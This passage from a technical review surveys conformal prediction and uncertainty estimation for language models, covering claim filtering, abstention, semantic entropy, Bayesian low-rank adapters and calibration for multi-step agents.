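Most of the claims the filter removed were probably sound. On Natural Questions, 76% of claims had support before filtering, so at most about 24% needed removing, but the filter removed about 89%. This is partly because of how claims are scored. The score multiplies a passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, and uses the passage with the highest product. "The tumour is benign" and "the tumour is malignant" can both be very similar to the same passage, even though it supports only one of them.

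Each model also judged the support for its own claims, so the filter and the evaluation could both miss an error that the model doesn't recognise. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the same 60 questions, with 30 for calibration and 30 for testing in each split, so they are less precise than averages over 100 separate experiments would be.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), an earlier study with the older models GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, reports measured coverage of 95.8% to 97.2% at a 95% target. The filter kept 4% to 31% of the claims. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave a non-empty reply only 10% of the time, and just 72% of those replies were fully supported.

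Better scores would preserve more of the text, and they do not require a larger model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another scored claims as well as or better than language models asked to rate each claim, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Different thresholds for different topics

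The guarantee is an average over prompts, so errors can concentrate in some topics. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) collected 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, and allowed up to three false claims in each. With a single threshold for all biographies, the error rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer views.

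The proposed remedy applies the reweighting method described earlier to groups of prompts chosen in advance. In the biography test, this made coverage accurate at every level of popularity. The filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

They also let the guarantee level vary with the prompt. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, enforcing a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. Their method chooses a level that should preserve at least 70% of the claims and reports that level to the user. On medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies. This seems more useful than a fixed level, since a reader can decide whether 63% is enough, but it does not make the answer more accurate.

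Choosing groups in advance is difficult when users can ask about anything. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts a suitable threshold for each prompt from a numerical representation of it, then divides the scores by that threshold before calibration. With an older model, Mistral 7B, a single threshold gave too much coverage on prompts about inventions and too little on those about landmarks, and the adjustment brought both close to the target. The formal guarantee still holds only on average over all prompts.

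### When the questions or the model change

Replacing the language model can break exchangeability even if users keep asking the same questions. Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to replies from the smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of replies without false claims fell below the target, especially on mathematics and when the target was high. A company that updates its model should therefore recalibrate the filter.

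In another experiment, some true claims in the test replies were replaced with plausible false ones. When the calibration replies were left unchanged, factuality fell sharply below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration replies brought factuality back to the target, but the filter then left many more replies empty. The scores did not separate the planted claims from true ones, so the filter could meet its target only by deleting both.

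*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reordered medical exam questions so that their difficulty changed over time, with errors about 2.7 times as common on the hard questions as on the easy ones. Two conformal baselines, one of them learn-then-test, exceeded a 20% error limit in all ten runs. On school mathematics problems with a 5% limit, conformal risk control had an error rate of 14.6% under one ordering. The paper's own method, designed to stay within its limit at every point in a stream, did so in all 16 tests.

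Some confidence estimates transfer to new kinds of data better than others. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated estimates on some languages or subjects and tested them on others. Its main method remained reliable on average, although the change of data voids its formal guarantee. A variant based on the probabilities of individual words was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the model's raw probabilities when transferred to mathematics.

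### Sampling several replies

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that returns a set of complete replies that probably includes an acceptable one. The model writes one reply at a time, and the method discards any whose estimated quality is too low or that is too similar to one already in the set. It stops when the estimated confidence in the whole set is high enough or it reaches a sampling limit. Learn-then-test chooses the thresholds for quality, similarity and stopping. For X-ray reports, a reply was acceptable if its findings agreed with a radiologist's.

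This method can't produce an acceptable reply if the model never writes one. Suppose that for 85% of questions each reply has a 50% chance of being acceptable, and for the other 15% the model always gives the same wrong answer. Four replies then give coverage of 0.85 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 80%, and more replies can't raise it above 85%. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore estimates the lowest achievable miss rate from calibration data and guarantees coverage only for target miss rates above that estimate.

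Users often want one answer or none. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) sample several replies, ask the model which ones match, and choose the reply with the most matches. If that reply has too few matches, the system says "I don't know". Conformal risk control sets the required number of matches so that at most a share α of all questions get a wrong answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) instead limits the selective error, the error rate among the questions the system answers.

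A robot controlled by a language model can ask a person for help instead of abstaining. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a planner that gets a short list of possible actions from a language model and uses conformal prediction to select a subset. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the table, one plastic and one metal. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.48 and the metal one 0.45, and the cut-off is 0.28, both actions enter the set and the robot asks which bowl to use. It acts without asking only when the set contains a single action. If the model is confident but wrong, that single action can be the wrong one, so the robot might put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

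### Uncertain weights and uncertain meanings

Bayesian methods for language models usually apply to fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a task. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the benefits are less clear for the original training, because the data sets are so large and the resulting models already seem reasonably well calibrated. It builds on low-rank adapters, which leave a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and add the product of two thin matrices:

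$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many.

The paper's method, Laplace-LoRA, applies the Laplace approximation described earlier to the trained adapter weights. It then samples output scores and averages the resulting predictions (*Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, 2026).

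Other versions differ in which weights they treat as uncertain. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) randomises only the matrix A, because earlier work had found this sufficient. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) randomises both matrices and allows distributions more flexible than the normal.

Adapter posteriors capture epistemic uncertainty about what the model should have learned from the fine-tuning data, but they treat the pretrained weights W₀ as known. If the model learned in pretraining that a dangerous growth pattern is harmless, every sampled model starts with that mistake, and the samples will give different answers about it only if their adapters happen to change the answer.

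*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which works with a single set of weights. The method samples several replies, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model describes a biopsy ten times, wording it differently each time. Six replies mean cancer, three mean benign and one means normal. The semantic entropy, which is the entropy over meanings, is 0.90 nats. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 nats. It would still give 2.30 nats if all ten replies meant cancer, even though the semantic entropy would then be zero.

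*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty about meaning, calculated for one given model. Calculating the epistemic part would require a posterior over the weights. High semantic entropy therefore need not indicate an error. For example, if a model is asked to name a European capital and answers "Paris" half the time and "London" the other half, its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, though both answers are correct.

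The opposite case, in which the model gives the same false answer in every sample, is more dangerous because the semantic entropy is zero. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that their abstention method has the same weakness, since all the replies match.

Calibration can show how common high-scoring false claims are, but not which replies contain them. If more than a tenth of the calibration replies contain a false claim with the highest possible score, the threshold for a 90% target equals that score, and the filter deletes every claim in every new reply. This preserves coverage but leaves the user with no text.

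### Agents that take many steps

If an agent takes ten actions and each step has 95% coverage, the miss probabilities add up to at most 50%, so coverage of the whole task is guaranteed to be only 50%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) notes that this bound holds for any dependence between the steps, but is too cautious when errors tend to occur together. Coverage of the whole task would be about 60% if errors were independent, and 95% if all the misses fell in the same tasks. Guaranteeing 90% with this bound requires 99% coverage at each step, which takes at least 99 calibration examples and produces larger prediction sets.

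Even the guarantee for a single step may fail. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's earlier decisions change the situations it meets later, and that whether a step was correct may depend on how the task ends. If an agent deletes a file at step two, its later steps may be unlike anything in the calibration data. The paper also warns that better calibration at each step does not ensure calibration over the whole task.

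A developer can avoid this problem by treating each complete task as a single example. For each calibration task, the developer records the highest nonconformity score that the correct action receives at any step, then uses the k-th smallest of these scores as the threshold for every step. If a new task is exchangeable with the calibration tasks and the agent operates in the same way, then with the chosen probability every set in that task contains the correct action. Rehman and Yeh also calibrate on whole questions and filter the answer only after the search has ended, so their guarantee does not require the searches within a question to be independent.

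*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) applies the same idea after a task has failed. It treats the record of the agent's actions as one input and returns a set of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability. If the set is steps four to six, an automated system can restore the state before step four and try again. A set of all the steps would also satisfy the guarantee, but the agent would have to start over.
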